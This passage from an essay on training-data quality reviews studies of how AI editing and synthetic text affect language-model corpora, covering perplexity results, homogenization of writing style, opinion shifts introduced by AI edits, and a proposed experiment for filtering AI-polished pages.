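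The only similarity between ToEdit and a writing assistant is that both leave most of the wording alone. ToEdit changes the tokens that were most predictable to the model, while a grammar checker tends to change the least predictable ones. An assistant also uses the whole draft as context, can rearrange sentences, and may edit a page that another assistant has already polished. The experiments support the idea that mostly human text remains useful after a model has changed some of it, but they didn't test the kind of editing found in published text.

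### Rephrasing web text on purpose

Some developers go much further than light editing and have a model rephrase web pages before training on them. *Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper that Zhu and colleagues discuss, reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers improved the models trained on them.

Text that a model writes from scratch has a poorer record. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks, stories and articles by Mixtral. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where lower is better:

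| Synthetic share of training text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 34.55 |
| 25% | 36.32 |
| 50% | 38.65 |
| 75% | 42.95 |
| 100% | 128.05 |

Replacing a quarter of the human text with synthetic text raised perplexity by 5%, and replacing all of it nearly quadrupled perplexity. Low shares of synthetic text didn't consistently do harm. With a different small model, OLMo-237M, perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was slightly lower with 25% synthetic text than with none. GPT-2's average score on seven general tests barely changed, from 41.69 with only human text to 41.62 when half the text was synthetic.

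*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rephrased text with textbook-style synthetic text and finds that most of the benefit comes from rephrasing. Textbook-style text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and did the most harm when the total amount of training data was small.

These results count against the idea that a model's wording is harmful in itself, since rephrasing usually changes more of the wording than light editing does. But a developer who rephrases pages controls things that a developer who crawls edited pages doesn't:

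| | Deliberate rephrasing | Edited pages in a crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | The developer has it | Usually unpublished |
| Share of the corpus | The developer sets it | Unknown |
| Model and instructions | The developer picks and tests them | Each writer picks their own |
| If the results are poor | The developer can leave the new text out | The developer has to find the pages first |

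Developers who rephrase web pages for training also have a different purpose from people who polish their own writing with AI. A developer rephrases a messy page to make its facts easier to learn, and can still train on the original for its style. A small business owner has a chatbot polish her website to make it sound professional, and the developer gets only the polished version.

### When many writers use the same assistant

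Light AI editing could make a corpus less varied, even though one edited page has little effect, because millions of people use a few similar models that may all push their writing in the same direction.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 participants from India and 58 from the United States. Each wrote four short English texts about a favorite food, a favorite celebrity or public figure, a favorite festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people in each country to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o:

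| Participants | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian | 24 | 36 |
| American | 29 | 29 |

The suggestions appeared in gray when the writer paused for a tenth of a second, and pressing tab accepted them. The writer then had to type at least one character before another suggestion appeared, so nobody could complete a whole text by pressing tab repeatedly.

With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They chose Western foods and other Western cultural items more often, and described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions saved both groups time, but saved the Americans more.

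The researchers assigned the suggestions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who chooses to use AI. But autocomplete can influence writers before they have decided what to say, while an assistant that edits a finished draft works with the food and festival the writer has already chosen. The study is therefore better evidence about writing with AI than about light editing.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied editing directly, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay.

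The researchers measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, as Thai and colleagues did for EditLens. The students' revisions shifted the meaning only a little and in different directions. The AI revisions shifted it more, mostly in the same direction whichever model did the editing, and moved the essays into a region of the embedding space where there were no human essays. The shifts were large even when the model was asked for only minimal edits.

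Abdulhai and colleagues report that the AI-edited essays were less diverse, in addition to shifting in a shared direction. The shift alone wouldn't prove a loss of variety, because moving every essay by the same amount would leave the distances between them unchanged. The models also used roughly twice as much positive and negative language, so the result wasn't simply blander prose.

This effect would matter more to a corpus builder as AI editing spreads. If assistants polish 5% of pages, the other 95% still contain plenty of unusual phrasing. If they polish most new pages, a filter could preserve variety only by discarding most new writing.

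### When an edit changes the writer's opinion

Some developers and researchers use text as evidence of what people think, for example by training a model on reviews or public comments to predict opinions. If AI editing has changed a page's conclusion, including that page can be worse for this purpose than leaving it out.

A student in Abdulhai and colleagues' dataset wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This contradicts the conclusion that America isn't ready, which Haiku kept and made more confident by dropping "perhaps". A corpus filter that detects heavy editing could easily miss such a change, because reversing a comparison takes only a few words.

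According to Abdulhai and colleagues, models told to fix only the grammar significantly changed the meaning of the essays. But the models were also given the expert's comments, some of which concerned the argument, so they may have been trying to follow both. The students had the same comments and changed their essays less, though they weren't told to fix only the grammar. The automatic measure of meaning may also be affected by changes in style. The result is a good reason to check what "grammar" edits do, but it doesn't show how often ordinary proofreading reverses opinions.

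In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini and had the other 45 write alone. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral than those by people who wrote alone. The heavy users also more often felt that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

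This comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one, because participants with access to the model decided how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The heavy users also had the model write much of their text, which goes well beyond light editing.

The same paper compares peer reviews for ICLR 2026. The 21% that a detector classified as AI-generated had scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on a submission's clarity and significance. The difference could partly reflect which reviewers use AI or which submissions they review. But a model trained on these reviews to judge research would learn to give higher scores either way.

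If edits changed opinions at random, a large sample would still give the right average on many questions, but edits that push in one direction don't cancel out. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 writers support a proposal, 400 oppose it and 100 are neutral, and that AI editing makes a tenth of the supporters and opponents sound neutral. The published texts would show 450 for, 360 against and 190 neutral, so neutrality would appear almost twice as common as it is.

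A filter can't restore the original opinions. Removing the edited texts helps only if the people who used AI originally held roughly the same views as everyone else. If non-native speakers use AI more often and also have different views on the proposal, removing their texts replaces one bias with another. A developer who needs accurate opinions would do better to find the writers' own drafts or survey answers than to rely on a filter.

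### A direct test

Zhu and colleagues compared edited with unedited text, but a program did the editing one token at a time. Drayson and colleagues used a detector to select training text, but tested this on human text and models' continuations. Mitchell compared training on filtered and unfiltered text, but all of his text was AI-generated. None of these experiments measures what a developer would gain by removing human pages that an AI assistant had polished.

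A direct test could start with a large collection of human pages from before ChatGPT. The researchers would have several assistants polish 30% of them, using requests that people really make, and would record how much each page changed. They would then train otherwise identical models on five versions of the collection:

| Version | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Untouched | All the original pages |
| Edited | 70% original pages and 30% polished ones |
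| Perfectly filtered | Only the 70% that nobody polished |
| Detector-filtered | The edited version, minus every page that a detector flags |
| Refilled | The perfectly filtered version, plus enough new human pages to restore its size |

Comparing the untouched and edited versions would show how much harm the polishing did, and comparing the edited and perfectly filtered versions would show the most that filtering could gain. Keeping the edited pages could be better even if polishing did some harm, because the filter leaves 30% less text. The refilled version would separate the effect of having less text from the effect of removing edited text. The detector-filtered version would reflect the loss of human pages that a real filter removes by mistake.

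The researchers would also need more than one measure. Perplexity on unedited writing, including writing by learners and dialect speakers, would show how well each model predicts what people write. Counting distinct phrases in the models' output would test for a loss of variety. To test for shifts in opinion, the researchers could include pages whose authors had stated their views separately, then check how well each model predicted those views.

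Anyone testing whether lightly edited text harms a model should repeat the test with several amounts of text. Under Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, edited text can seem harmless in a small corpus but still limit what a model learns from a much larger one.
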